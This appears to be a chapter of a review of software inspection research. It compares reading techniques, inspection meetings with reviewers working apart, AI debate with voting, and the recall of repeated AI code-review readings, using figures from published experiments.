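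The readers with an assigned class found more defects of that class than everyone else did, and about as many of the others. Concentrating on one class therefore didn't make them noticeably worse at finding the rest, which is better than any case in the table above, where L is always below P. This result supports the argument that individuals read better with an assigned class, and if it holds generally, teams should benefit too.

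Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent, and their results fully matched the original results. Other researchers found less benefit using the same two documents. Defect-based reading gave no significant advantage with 30 students in Bari or with 24 in Linköping. With 50 students at Strathclyde, it helped on the cruise-control document but not on the water-level monitor document.

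Hayes combined the results of these five experiments and found that the size of the effect varied too much for one average to describe it. Regnell and colleagues report two possible explanations. The American readers may have known the notation better, or they may have been more used to cruise control, which was less common in European cars. The Strathclyde result fits badly with the second explanation, because these European students benefited on the cruise-control document, which should have been unfamiliar to them.

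### Perspectives at NASA

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading with professional developers who wrote flight software for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve people took part in a pilot study in November 1994, and 14 others in the main run in June 1995. On the first day, everyone read two requirements documents in the usual NASA way, looking for types of problem that the organisation had collected over time. Two days later, they learned to read as a designer, a tester or a user, and read two more documents.

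On each day, participants read one document from NASA's own field and one describing a cash machine or a parking garage. Each document had 15 to 29 planted defects. Participants worked alone, and the researchers pooled the findings of every possible group of three, with one reader from each perspective in the perspective groups. The figures below are average recall.

| | One reader, usual way | One reader, perspective | Three readers, usual way | Three readers, perspectives |
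|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general documents | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| Pilot, NASA documents | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Main run, general documents | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| Main run, NASA documents | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

In the main run, the improvement was statistically significant for teams on both kinds of document, but for individuals only on the general documents. None of the pilot differences were significant at the 0.05 level.

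Basili and colleagues were surprised that individual readers improved, because they had expected the benefit to appear mainly in teams. The individual improvement may also explain most of the teams' gain. Using individual scores for the general documents in the main run, the simple formula for the detection curve predicts a gain of about 12 percentage points for a team of three, and the actual gain was 14. The formula is only approximate, but the small difference suggests that dividing the work added little.

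The gain itself is also less certain because everyone read in the usual way first and from a perspective second, and no group used the usual way on both days. Practice might have improved the second reading anyway. The researchers chose this order because people who had just learned a perspective might have been unable to stop using it, and because they wanted to train all the volunteers.

Tiredness may have added to the problem. Reviewers read the general documents after the NASA documents on the first day and before them on the second. The researchers acknowledge that this order favoured perspective-based reading on the general documents, where the individual gain was largest.

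In two later student experiments reviewed by Regnell and colleagues, reading from an assigned perspective also worked better than unaided reading on the cash-machine and parking-garage documents. One was run twice at Kaiserslautern, with 25 and 26 students, and the other at Maryland with 66. The Kaiserslautern researchers also tested whether readers with different perspectives were better at finding different classes of defect, and found no significant difference.

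### Checklists against perspectives at Bosch

The NASA experiment compared assigned perspectives with the reviewers' usual way of reading. At Bosch Telecom, Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspectives with a checklist, using program code instead of requirements. Sixty professional developers took part, 20 in each of three studies, during a training course on inspection.

Every developer read one piece of code with the checklist and another from an assigned perspective. In each study, one group started with the checklist and the other with the perspective, so practice could not consistently favour either method. The pieces of code were 375 to 915 lines long and had 8 to 16 known defects. Most of the defects were planted and were of a kind that testing usually found.

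The tester's instructions were to draw a diagram of which functions call which, start with the functions that call no others, and write test cases that exercise every branch and loop. The tester then ran each test mentally and compared the result with the specification. The code analyst, the other perspective, worked out and described what each function did, then compared the description with the specification.

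The researchers pooled the findings of pairs, each with one tester and one analyst when using perspectives. Average recall ranged from 58% to 78% across the three studies and two methods. The reported effect sizes imply that perspectives raised recall by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points in the three studies, with one-sided p-values of 0.007, 0.10 and 0.02. Combining these with the researchers' chosen method gives a p-value of about 0.001. (The article gives a much smaller figure because it uses two degrees of freedom where the method needs six.)

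With perspectives, average reading time rose from 115 to 146 minutes in the first study and from 119 to 133 in the second, but fell from 168 to 151 in the third. Reading time per defect found was lower with perspectives in all three studies, although the difference was significant at the 0.05 level only in the second. Still, 57% of the developers called the checklist the easiest method to use, compared with 18% for perspectives and 22% for their everyday way of reading.

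These are the strongest results in favour of perspectives, because the studies used many professionals, code from real products and a balanced order. The main doubt is about the checklist, which the researchers assembled from existing checklists and books on C, not from the defects that Bosch's own developers tended to make. Its first question was whether the code declared all variables before using them, which a C compiler checks automatically. The planted defects were supposed to be ones that compilers and similar tools could not detect, so at least one question had readers look for a defect that was unlikely to be there. The perspective procedures instead had readers compare every function with its specification.

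The Bosch article also reports recall only for teams. It therefore cannot show whether the pairs did better because their members had different tasks, or because writing tests or descriptions helps any reader find more than answering a list of questions does.

*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) found an even larger difference in a smaller experiment. It tested 18 practitioners on designs in UML, the diagram notation used in the team-size study by Boodoo and colleagues. Teams with assigned perspectives found 58% of the defects on average, 41% more than teams with a checklist, and spent 58% less time on each defect.

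### Do different perspectives reveal different defects?

Regnell and colleagues tested the assumption behind the team argument. They gave each of 30 master's students at Lund University either the cash-machine or the parking-garage document from the NASA experiment. Ten students read as users, ten as designers and ten as testers, and five in each group read each document. Average recall was 25%, close to that of the NASA professionals on these documents. The three perspectives did not differ significantly in recall, in defects found per hour, or in which defects their readers found.

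Mixing perspectives made almost no difference to how many defects a team would find, based on the article's list of what each student found. For the parking garage, three readers would find an average of 14.3 of the 30 defects, whether they had different perspectives or the same one. For the cash machine, one student has no findings in the list but 13 defects in another table. Without that student, mixed teams would find an average of 15.4 of the 29 defects and same-perspective teams 15.0.

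The experiment could still have missed a small effect. Regnell and colleagues ran simulations to show that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences between perspectives, but they simulated ten readers per perspective on a single document. In the actual experiment, only five students per perspective read each document, so it was less able to detect such differences than the simulated one.

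The NASA researchers had seen some signs of specialisation. In the general documents, readers assigned to each perspective found a few defects that nobody with another perspective found. With so few readers per perspective, however, this would often happen by chance, even if they had all read the same way.

The Lund experiment had no checklist group and no unaided group, so it does not contradict the finding that perspectives help individuals, but it weakens the case for giving people *different* perspectives. If three people reading as testers find as much as three reading as a tester, a designer and a user, the benefit probably comes from having a demanding task rather than from dividing up the work.

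### Students in Osaka and Brazil

*An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, by Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, reports a December 2001 experiment with 59 third-year students at Osaka University. The students inspected UML diagrams of a seminar system or a hospital system, each with 15 planted defects. The 21 students who used a checklist had an average recall of 70%, and the 38 who read from an assigned perspective had 69%. The two percentages do not seem to measure the same thing, so they may not show that the methods were equally effective.

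Students with a checklist inspected all the diagrams, while those with a perspective saw only the ones relevant to their role. On average, checklist readers spent 63 minutes in total and 6.2 minutes per defect, which implies about ten defects each. Perspective readers spent 51 minutes and 10.2 minutes per defect, which implies about five. The 69% therefore appears to be a share of only the defects in the diagrams each person saw. Within those diagrams, the two methods worked about equally well, but perspective readers took longer to find each defect.

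When Sabaliauskaite and colleagues pooled the findings of three readers, the checklist teams did better than the perspective teams. The experiment's design made this likely. Only the user perspective covered the activity diagrams and only the implementer perspective covered the component diagrams, so seven of the 15 defects had just one reader looking for them in a perspective team. In a checklist team, all three readers looked for every defect. If each reader has a 70% chance of finding a defect, the chance that at least one of three independent readers finds it is 97%. The result is a good reason not to divide the documents among readers, but it is not evidence that a checklist is a better way to read them.

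The Brazilian experiments followed the NASA design more closely. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports two replications with 18 undergraduates each, at two universities in São Carlos. The students read the cash-machine and parking-garage documents, first with a checklist and later from a perspective. Average individual recall rose from 11.4% with a checklist to 13.3% with a perspective in one replication, and from 12.1% to 14.3% in the other. Neither increase was significant, nor was the difference between simulated teams in either replication. With the two replications combined, however, students found significantly more defects per hour with a perspective (3.9) than with a checklist (3.0).

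The results for recall count as negative, but they are not very different from the positive ones. Across both replications, recall rose from 11.7% to 13.8%, a relative improvement of 18%. In the NASA pilot, the improvement on the same two documents was 21%, which was also not statistically significant. Both experiments are consistent with a modest benefit, but practice could also explain the improvement, since both students and professionals used perspectives second.

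### Why do the results conflict?

The studies disagree partly because they compared perspectives with different alternatives. The Kaiserslautern and Maryland students had no instructions in the comparison condition, so those experiments show only that a perspective is better than no instructions. NASA's developers already had a method developed over years of reviews, and a perspective made no significant difference to individual recall on their own kind of document. At Bosch, the alternative was a general checklist.

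Checklists can work better than these experiments suggest. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood on object-oriented code in which a checklist was the most effective method. They also cite a comparison by Wohlin and colleagues of 31 sets of results from earlier inspections, in which checklists again did best. That comparison is hard to interpret because it combines inspections of different documents by different people. Still, given that comparison and the Osaka result, it would be unwise to assume that any perspective will beat any checklist. Porter, Votta and Basili found that a checklist was no better than unaided reading, but their finding applies to the checklist they used, and a list based on an organisation's own frequent defects might do better.

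Practice could explain the gains at NASA, but not those at Bosch, where half the developers used a perspective first. The Bosch researchers also tested whether experience with one method had carried over to the other and found no sign of it.

Simulated teams cause a different problem. A few dozen readers can form a huge number of teams, but the same people appear in many of them. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues made about 66 billion comparisons between groups of teams, all from the findings of 59 students. The checklist groups won nearly all of them, but a few unusually good or poor readers could affect billions of comparisons at once. Basili and colleagues dealt with this overlap by reassigning readers between the two conditions in every possible way and checking how often a difference as large as theirs appeared. Their p-values are therefore more informative than a count of winning teams.

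The effect of using professionals is also hard to separate from the effect of who ran the experiment, because the people who developed the methods ran all the experiments with professionals. All four sets of results from professionals (NASA, Bosch, Lucent and the 18 practitioners who read design diagrams) favoured the new methods in at least some comparisons, while results from students were mixed. Laitenberger, who co-wrote the NASA article, also took part in the Kaiserslautern, Bosch and design-diagram studies. Shull, another co-author, ran the later Maryland experiment. The two clearest successes for defect-based reading both came from Porter and Votta.

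None of these experiments shows a significant advantage for perspective-based reading without one of its developers among the researchers. The developers' results may still be right, because people who know a method well may teach it better, and Basili and Shull also co-authored the Brazilian report, which found no significant advantage in recall. An organisation that adopts the method from a written description should expect a smaller gain than Bosch's, at least until it has checked its own results.

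The evidence for giving readers an active task is stronger than the evidence for giving each reader a different task. The Maryland students who looked for one class of defect found more of that class without missing more of the rest, and the NASA teams improved about as much as better individual reading would predict. Researchers at Lund and Kaiserslautern looked for specialisation and did not find it. None of these experiments compared a team of testers with a team that had a good checklist, which would be the most useful next test.

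### Who gains from more guidance?

The benefit of a perspective seems to depend on whether a reader already has a working method. In the Maryland experiment with 66 students, readers with low or medium experience found significantly more defects with a perspective than without one, but those with high experience did not. The researcher used a looser significance threshold, 0.10, for these comparisons. Readers with a perspective also found fewer defects per hour, so finding the extra defects took more time.

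Less experienced NASA developers tended to follow the procedure more closely, and one said that having a perspective helped to focus the questions. More experienced developers were more likely to drop the procedure, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." The developers' comments suggest that this was especially tempting with NASA's own documents, which may be why perspectives helped less there. Years of experience in the assigned role, such as testing, had little connection with recall.

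More detailed instructions are not necessarily better. In an experiment at Trondheim with 48 students, one group used the NASA perspectives and another used a version with more guidance on how to apply them. The second group took significantly longer and reported fewer possible defects, and its recall was no higher. A team with some inexperienced reviewers could sensibly start with a short procedure that makes each of them write something checkable, such as tests with expected results. Imposing the same procedure on an expert who already finds most of the defects would be harder to justify.

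## Do reviewers find more by conferring or by working apart?

Fagan built his inspections around a meeting because his teams found most of their errors there. Many engineers came to share his view. Votta, a researcher at AT&T, asked developers on the company's telephone-switch project what made inspections effective. According to the 1995 review by Porter and colleagues, 79% of the developers mentioned synergy, meaning that people working together find faults that none of them would find alone. The review compares this to a subarctic survival training exercise in which groups do better than individuals who aren't experts in arctic survival.

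If synergy is the main reason inspections work, reviewers should find few defects before the meeting and many during it. Researchers can check this by collecting each reviewer's list before the meeting and comparing it with the team's final list.

### Counting gains and losses

A meeting gain is a defect that somebody first notices during the meeting. A meeting loss is a defect that a reviewer found beforehand but the team leaves off its final list, because the others rejected it or nobody raised it.

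Anna and Ben's merged lists contained seven of the ten defects in their program. Suppose they now meet, find one more defect together, and dismiss two that only Anna had noticed. Their final list has six defects, one fewer than if they had merged their lists without meeting. The discussion still looks useful because one of the six is a meeting gain.

A gain rate is therefore of little use without the losses. Comparing the final list with the nominal team's list accounts for both. The fairest test also gives the nominal team the hours a meeting would take, so its members can keep reading alone.

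### Why did one study find 5% and another 30%?

In Votta's 1993 study of design inspections at AT&T, reviewers found about 95% of the defects before they met and only about 5% in the meetings. Later accounts, all co-written by Votta, disagree about how many inspections he studied. The article on the Lucent experiment gives 50, *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) gives 20, and the 1995 review gives 13. The last figure is the most credible because the review also plots each inspection's result separately.

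Votta estimated the total working time for his alternative to a meeting, in which the author interviews reviewers one at a time, as

3ka + 3t(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

where k is the number of reviewers, a is the ten minutes needed to start and finish an interview, t is the two hours a meeting would take, and each p is the share of the faults that one reviewer found. The threes appear to represent three people at each interview. If four reviewers had found all the faults between them, with no overlap, the interviews would take eight person-hours. A two-hour meeting of four reviewers, a moderator and a recorder would take 12.

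The Lucent experiment on team size produced a very different gain rate. Porter and colleagues found that 30% of the defects in those code inspections came from meetings. The rate varied widely, with no gains at all in many meetings and about 80% in some. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the difference from Votta's result:

- Votta studied designs, while the Lucent teams inspected code.
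- Design inspections usually involve more people, who find more between them before they meet.
- Design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, because a design defect can do more damage.

McCarthy and colleagues found another possible reason when they talked to developers. Some reviewers searched for defects while reading alone and used the meeting mainly to report them, while others read the code only to understand it and searched for defects in the meeting. High gain rates were strongly associated with particular developers, whichever team they were on. A high rate may therefore mean that reviewers had not looked for defects beforehand, rather than that they worked well together.

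The researchers also returned to an observer's notes from the Lucent meetings, which were detailed enough to use for 40% of the inspections. In these, only 30% of the meeting gains followed a visible group discussion. If that proportion held for all the inspections, discussion would account for about 9% of the defects found, much closer to Votta's figure. It could account for more, because a reviewer may learn something early in a meeting that leads to a discovery much later. Still, many of the gains seem to have come from one person looking at the code a second time, which does not require a meeting.

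### What if reviewers spend the time alone?

McCarthy and colleagues tested this directly in spring 1995 with 21 graduate students at the University of Maryland, in seven teams of three. The students inspected the requirements documents for the water-level monitor and the cruise control, which had 42 and 26 known faults. Researchers had used the same documents to test defect-based reading.

Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours. In some teams, members read the document alone to understand it, without taking notes, and then searched for faults in a meeting. In others, members searched alone and then met. In the remaining teams, members searched alone twice and never met, and the researchers merged their lists. The table shows average recall, with the number of inspections in brackets.

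| | Water-level monitor | Cruise control | Both documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alone, then search in a meeting | 38% (1) | 15% (4) | 19% |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1) | 23% (2) | 23% |
| Search alone twice | 47% (4) | 42% (1) | 46% |

The last column exaggerates the advantage of working apart. Four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, compared with two of the eight with a meeting, and teams generally found a larger share of the faults in that document. Teams that worked apart also did better on each document separately, but several of those averages come from a single team.

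The difference seems to arise because the second search found more new faults than the meeting did. Faults lost in meetings don't explain it, since teams that searched alone and then met lost only about 5% of what they had found.

Meetings might still be worthwhile if they revealed kinds of fault that people rarely find alone. Nine faults in the water-level document and three in the cruise-control document turned up more often in inspections with meetings. However, the researchers' simulations showed that an experiment of this size often couldn't distinguish faults that really need a meeting from those that turned up more often by chance.

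Porter repeated the comparison in autumn 1996 with 27 professional developers. Inspections without meetings again found more defects, and there was still no convincing evidence that meetings were better at finding particular faults.

A separate experiment was less favourable to working apart. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared review with and without meetings in 24 groups of three, all using the same review software. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort but did not find significantly more defects. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) reanalysed the data from Porter's and Johnson's research programmes within a common framework and found "many striking similarities". The two had designed their experiments independently, so their agreement is more convincing than a repetition by the same group would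 be.

The largest comparison comes from ordinary work at Lucent. Perpich, Perry and colleagues (1997), in *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections*, examined records of almost 3,000 inspections, some with meetings and some in which the work's author collected comments from reviewers at their desks. In new code, 202 desk inspections found an average of 30 defects per thousand lines, and 441 with meetings found 29.

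For repairs to existing code, inspections with a meeting found an average of 3.7 defects per thousand lines, about 19% more than the 3.1 found without one. The difference was statistically significant. Perpich and colleagues dismissed it as effectively zero because both averages are much smaller than those for new code, but it could matter to a team that mostly repairs old code.

Nobody assigned these inspections at random, so the difference may not be due to the meetings. Repairs that went to a meeting were more than twice as long on average, and developers may have called meetings for the more difficult ones. The result for new code has the same weakness, because finding similar numbers of defects per line shows that the two methods are equally effective only if the code inspected by each had similar numbers per line to begin with.

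Meetings also cause delays. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a 1997 literature review by Bruce Hungerford, who found studies in which inspection meetings slowed projects by an average of two weeks because the participants were hard to coordinate. Lucent's developers also had to coordinate across countries, and those in Denver and Sydney had no working hours in common.

Perpich and colleagues built a web tool that let reviewers comment on lines of code at any time. The code's author and the moderator then decided what to do about each comment. Reviewers could read one another's comments throughout, as in most code review today, so they were not strictly a nominal team. The records of desk inspections therefore don't show whether reading a colleague's comments helps people find further defects or discourages them from looking.

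### Why meetings lose defects

Halling and Biffl (2002), in *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, compared the defects that 31 teams had listed for a requirements document before and after their meetings. The merged lists from before the meetings contained significantly more defects, both minor and severe, than the final lists. Teams that put more effort into the meeting found more new defects there, but on average teams lost more defects in the meeting than they gained.

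*An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings* (Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, 2003) reports that in an earlier experiment with students at Vienna University of Technology, meetings lost 32.2% of the defects that reviewers had brought to them and added 23.2%, leaving teams about 9% worse off. The results varied so much between teams that some probably benefited from meeting. In the Maryland experiment on defect-based reading, which had 48 students, the gains and losses from meeting were roughly equal.

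Halling and Biffl also confirmed earlier reports that teams are less likely to lose a defect if several members found it beforehand. When only one reader noticed a defect, that reader has to convince colleagues who read the same passage and saw nothing wrong with it.

These are also the defects that make an extra reader worthwhile. If three independent readers each have a 30% chance of finding any given defect, about two thirds of the defects on their merged list will be ones that only one reader noticed. At Lucent the proportion was probably higher, because reviewers' lists typically had nothing in common. A team that rejects whatever its members cannot agree on may lose most of the benefit of having more than one reader.

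The 1995 review lists several ways groups go wrong. Some members leave the work to others or go along with the majority. Some keep quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, and one person may dominate the discussion. Members may also fail to understand a colleague's point well enough to build on it. Parnas and Weiss objected more simply that usually only two people can interact at once while everyone else listens. Counts of gains and losses can't show how much each of these problems contributes.

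### What are meetings good for?

In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, meetings were significantly better at removing false reports, and participants preferred them. Sauer and colleagues had also argued that a group's advantage lies mainly in judging reports. This makes sense because a reviewer who has misunderstood some code may need only a sentence from a colleague to see the mistake.

At Lucent, only 13% of the issues reviewers raised during preparation were true defects. About half turned out to need no change, and the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. The meetings suppressed about 26% of reviewers' issues.

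If reviewers bring 100 issues to a meeting, including 13 true defects, and the meeting discards 26, 74 remain. Even if none of the discarded issues is a true defect, the author still has to deal with nearly five other issues for each true defect. The meetings seem to have been better at removing false alarms than style issues. Only 22% of the issues recorded in meetings needed no change, compared with about half of those from preparation, but 60% of the meeting issues concerned style or maintenance. Porter and colleagues suggested leaving much of this work to automated tools and coding standards.

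If groups are best at judging reports, a meeting could be limited to that. Grünbacher and colleagues tried this with 37 students in seven teams. Each student first searched a 47-page requirements document alone. Voting software then showed each team its members' combined reports. Every member rated each report from 1 (no defect) to 5 (major defect), and the team discussed only the reports whose ratings differed widely. Nobody was supposed to look for new defects at this stage.

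These meetings removed an average of 15.5% of the false reports and lost 2.7% of the real defects. Four of the seven teams lost none, and one team accounted for most of the loss. The average effort per meeting was 100 minutes, compared with 293 in the earlier Vienna experiment. The two experiments used different students, and the earlier teams also had to look for new defects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the narrower task.

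Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm a lost defect would do. If a merged list has 100 reports, 20 of them real, then at the Vienna rates the team would remove about 12 false reports and lose about half a real defect on average. That is 23 false reports removed for each real defect lost. If each false report takes ten minutes to deal with, the team saves a little under four hours per lost defect, before counting the time spent in the meeting. That saving would justify losing a trivial defect, but not one that could bring down a telephone exchange.

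The discussion may have added little. Grünbacher and colleagues also tried deleting every report whose average rating fell below a fixed threshold, without discussing it. This sorted the reports about as well as discussion did and reduced the effort to 80 minutes. A higher threshold removed more false reports but also more real defects, so a team would still have to decide how many real defects it would risk losing.

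Meetings also spread knowledge of the code, give a project a clear milestone, and let a group agree on what the author should change. Researchers have found these benefits hard to measure, but a manager may reasonably hold a meeting for one of them. The evidence is against holding one mainly to find more defects.

### Debate and voting among models

AI models can also confer. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' answers and revises its own, usually for a few rounds. A vote decides the final answer. A simpler alternative is to skip the revision and vote on the first answers.

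Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared conferring with working apart, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. The seven tests included arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common-sense questions. In some debates every copy received all the others' answers, in some it received only a few, and in some a central copy combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy across the seven tests, where "best debate" means the most accurate of nine combinations of debate format and length.

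| | One copy | Vote by five copies | Best debate (two rounds) | Same format, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.5% |

Voting beat the best debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But Qwen's advantage from voting comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where voting was right 99% of the time and the best debate 76%. Without arithmetic, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting's lead shrinks to about two percentage points without arithmetic. In Choi and colleagues' test of a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, voting still accounted for most of the improvement over a single copy.

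The researchers explain these results with a mathematical model of debate. Each copy starts with a weight on each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When it receives an answer from another copy, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose each copy has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of being right. A copy then receives one answer from another. There is a 60% chance that this answer is right, which raises the first copy's chance of being right to 7/11, or about 64%. There is a 40% chance that it is wrong, which lowers the first copy's chance to 6/11, or about 55%. The expected value after the exchange is

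0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

so on average the exchange changes nothing. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A copy may become more confident or change its mind during the debate, but it is no more likely to move towards the truth than its starting beliefs already implied.

Voting does help in the same model, if the right answer is the most likely one to begin with. If five copies independently answer a two-option question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. More copies would raise this further, but copies of one AI model may make the same mistakes, and voting then helps less.

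The proof assumes that each answer counts only as a vote. In a real discussion, one participant may point to a line of code that settles the question, and the others can check it. Participants who can recognise a good argument should then move towards the right answer more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they modified it to give correct answers more influence than wrong ones. Stronger models may be better at recognising a correct argument, so the results for these small models may underestimate what debate can do now.

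Reviewing code also differs from answering a question because reviewers produce lists of defects rather than one answer the group can agree on, and each reviewer may miss most of the defects. If three independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding any given defect, at least two of them will find it only 22% of the time. A majority vote on their reports would therefore keep fewer real defects than one reviewer would find alone, although it would also remove many false alarms. Voting is better suited to an overall verdict, such as whether a program is correct, as long as each reviewer is right more often than not. For lists of defects, it is better to keep every report at first and then judge each one separately.

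### One stage to search, another to refute

Some AI review systems search for defects in one stage, then check each report in a later stage and delete those that seem wrong. The later stage does what review meetings did best, and it doesn't need to find new defects.

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities. Fixed rules first decide which changed files to review and what to check in each. A separate AI agent then reviews each file and can search the rest of the project for relevant code. When the agent finishes, another call to the same underlying model receives only the agent's comments and the changes to that file.

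This last stage tries to refute each comment. It deletes a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it or shows that it misdescribes the code. A comment that depends on code elsewhere in the project stays, because the agent may have seen evidence that the checking stage lacks. The checking stage cannot add comments. If the program cannot read the checking stage's response, every comment stays.

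This rule keeps a report unless there is evidence against it, which should protect reports that only one reviewer made. In a meeting, a reviewer who is alone in noticing a defect often has to persuade the others. The rule may also keep many false reports, particularly those about interactions between files.

Li and colleagues tested OpenCodeReview on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 review comments that experienced engineers had verified. They compared it with the review commands in two general coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, OpenCodeReview made 889 comments, of which 301 matched a verified one. Claude Code made 5,980, of which 435 matched. OpenCodeReview therefore had higher precision than Claude Code (34% against 7%) but lower recall (20% against 29%).

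OpenCodeReview had higher precision but lower recall than Claude Code with all five models the researchers tested in both tools. With GPT-5.5, it had higher precision and recall than Codex. A valid comment that was missing from the engineers' list counted as wrong, so the true precision of all three tools may be higher.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code's 134 extra matches came with 5,091 additional comments, or 38 for each extra match. Few developers would read that many comments to find one more problem, but it could be worth the cost of having another model read them.

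Li and colleagues credit the refuting stage with much of the higher precision and say that it preserves recall. Their experiment can't confirm either claim, because OpenCodeReview also differs from the other tools in how it chooses files, what its agents can search, and how it divides the work. They did not test OpenCodeReview without the refuting stage, or compare the filtered comments with everything the agents had reported.

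Such a test would take little effort, because the same comments could serve for both conditions. Researchers would need to count how many false reports and how many real defects the refuting stage deleted, as Grünbacher and colleagues did for their student teams. They should also keep a separate count of the defects that only one agent reported, since human teams are most likely to lose those.

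## How much does each further AI reading find?

Running a model several times on the same work and pooling its reports is the closest AI counterpart to adding inspectors to a nominal team. The benefit of each further reading depends on how much the readings differ.

### Why do readings by the same model differ?

A language model writes its review one small piece of text at a time, usually picking each piece at random, weighted toward the more likely ones. An early choice, such as which function to examine first, affects everything that follows. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. At temperature zero, the model almost always picks the most likely piece, so repeated readings are nearly the same.

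A single reading may also end before the model has reported everything it could find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to plant between one and nine security flaws in long source files. It then asked five small or older models, including the one that had planted the flaws, to list every type of flaw present. In C files, the recall of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94% with one flaw to 46% with nine, but in Python files it rose from 51% to 59%, so models do not always stop early.

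Real code changes show a similar decline. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. In half of them, human reviewers had raised issues, about 950 in total, that the developers then fixed. The other half had no known issues. One AI review tool found 38% of the issues in pull requests with one issue, but only 9% in those with five or more. Pull requests with many issues may also be harder to review for other reasons.

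If each reading stops after a few finds, different readings may report different issues. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times, only 27 issues appeared in all five runs, though even the weakest of the 16 models they tested found about 80 in a single run. Many of these issues concern design or maintainability, so not all are strictly defects. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also reports that no model gave consistent results across three identical runs.

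In other experiments, further readings repeated earlier results much more often. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, scanned ten small web applications five times with each of five Claude configurations. Of the 158 flaws that both Claude and Snyk's own scanner reported, 134 turned up in all five scans. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 patches a second time, and none of its verdicts changed, although a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of change of up to 16%.

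These results are compatible because some defects are much easier to find than others. The web applications contained many familiar flaws, such as database passwords written into the code, which a model finds almost every time, so rereading can't add much. Rereading helps most with defects that a model finds on some readings and misses on others.

### From one reading to eight

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much each further reading finds, from one reading to eight. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote short Python programs for 540 problems. Each problem came with a written specification, some tests the model could see and others it could not. Dong kept the programs that passed the visible tests and called them defective if they failed the hidden ones. There were 110 defective programs, and Dong drew 150 correct ones at random for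 comparison.

An AI reviewer from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then read every program eight times. It saw the specification and the visible tests but not the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if at least one reading reported a problem serious enough to block it. Dong averaged over every subset of the eight readings, so their order doesn't affect the curve.

The table compares the results with the simple detection curve, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The 4.5% is calculated from Dong's other figures.

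| | One reading | Eight readings, predicted | Eight readings, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective programs flagged | 10.7% | 60% | 30.0% |
| Correct programs flagged | about 4.5% | 31% | 16.0% |

Eight readings found nearly three times as many defective programs as one, but only half as many as the formula predicts. The 95% confidence interval for the 30.0% runs from 20.0% to 40.7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Human inspection teams also found fewer defects than the formula predicts. In both cases, the basic reason is that some defects are much easier to find than others.

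The number of defects that further readings would find is less certain. Dong fitted a curve to the results that levels off at 31.5%, which suggests that the reviewer had already found nearly everything it could. But the eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, more than the one-point limit Dong had set in advance for calling the curve flat, so Dong treats 31.5% as an extrapolation, not a measured ceiling.

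Two invented mixtures of defects show how little eight readings reveal about the rest of the curve. Both roughly reproduce Dong's figures.

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy defects (95% chance per reading) | 7% of defects | 7% of defects |
| Harder defects | 40%, with a 10% chance | 28%, with a 12% chance |
| All other defects | 53%, never found | 65%, with a 1% chance |
| Recall after one reading | 11% | 11% |
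| Recall after eight readings | 30% | 30% |
| Gain from the eighth reading | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Recall after 100 readings | 47% | 76% |

A team that stopped after eight readings could not tell which mixture it had. In mixture A, more than half of the defects need a different reviewer or method. In mixture B, the same reviewer would eventually find most of them, but only after far more readings than anyone would normally run. Dong's statistical test showed no sign of a group of defects that the reviewer could never find.

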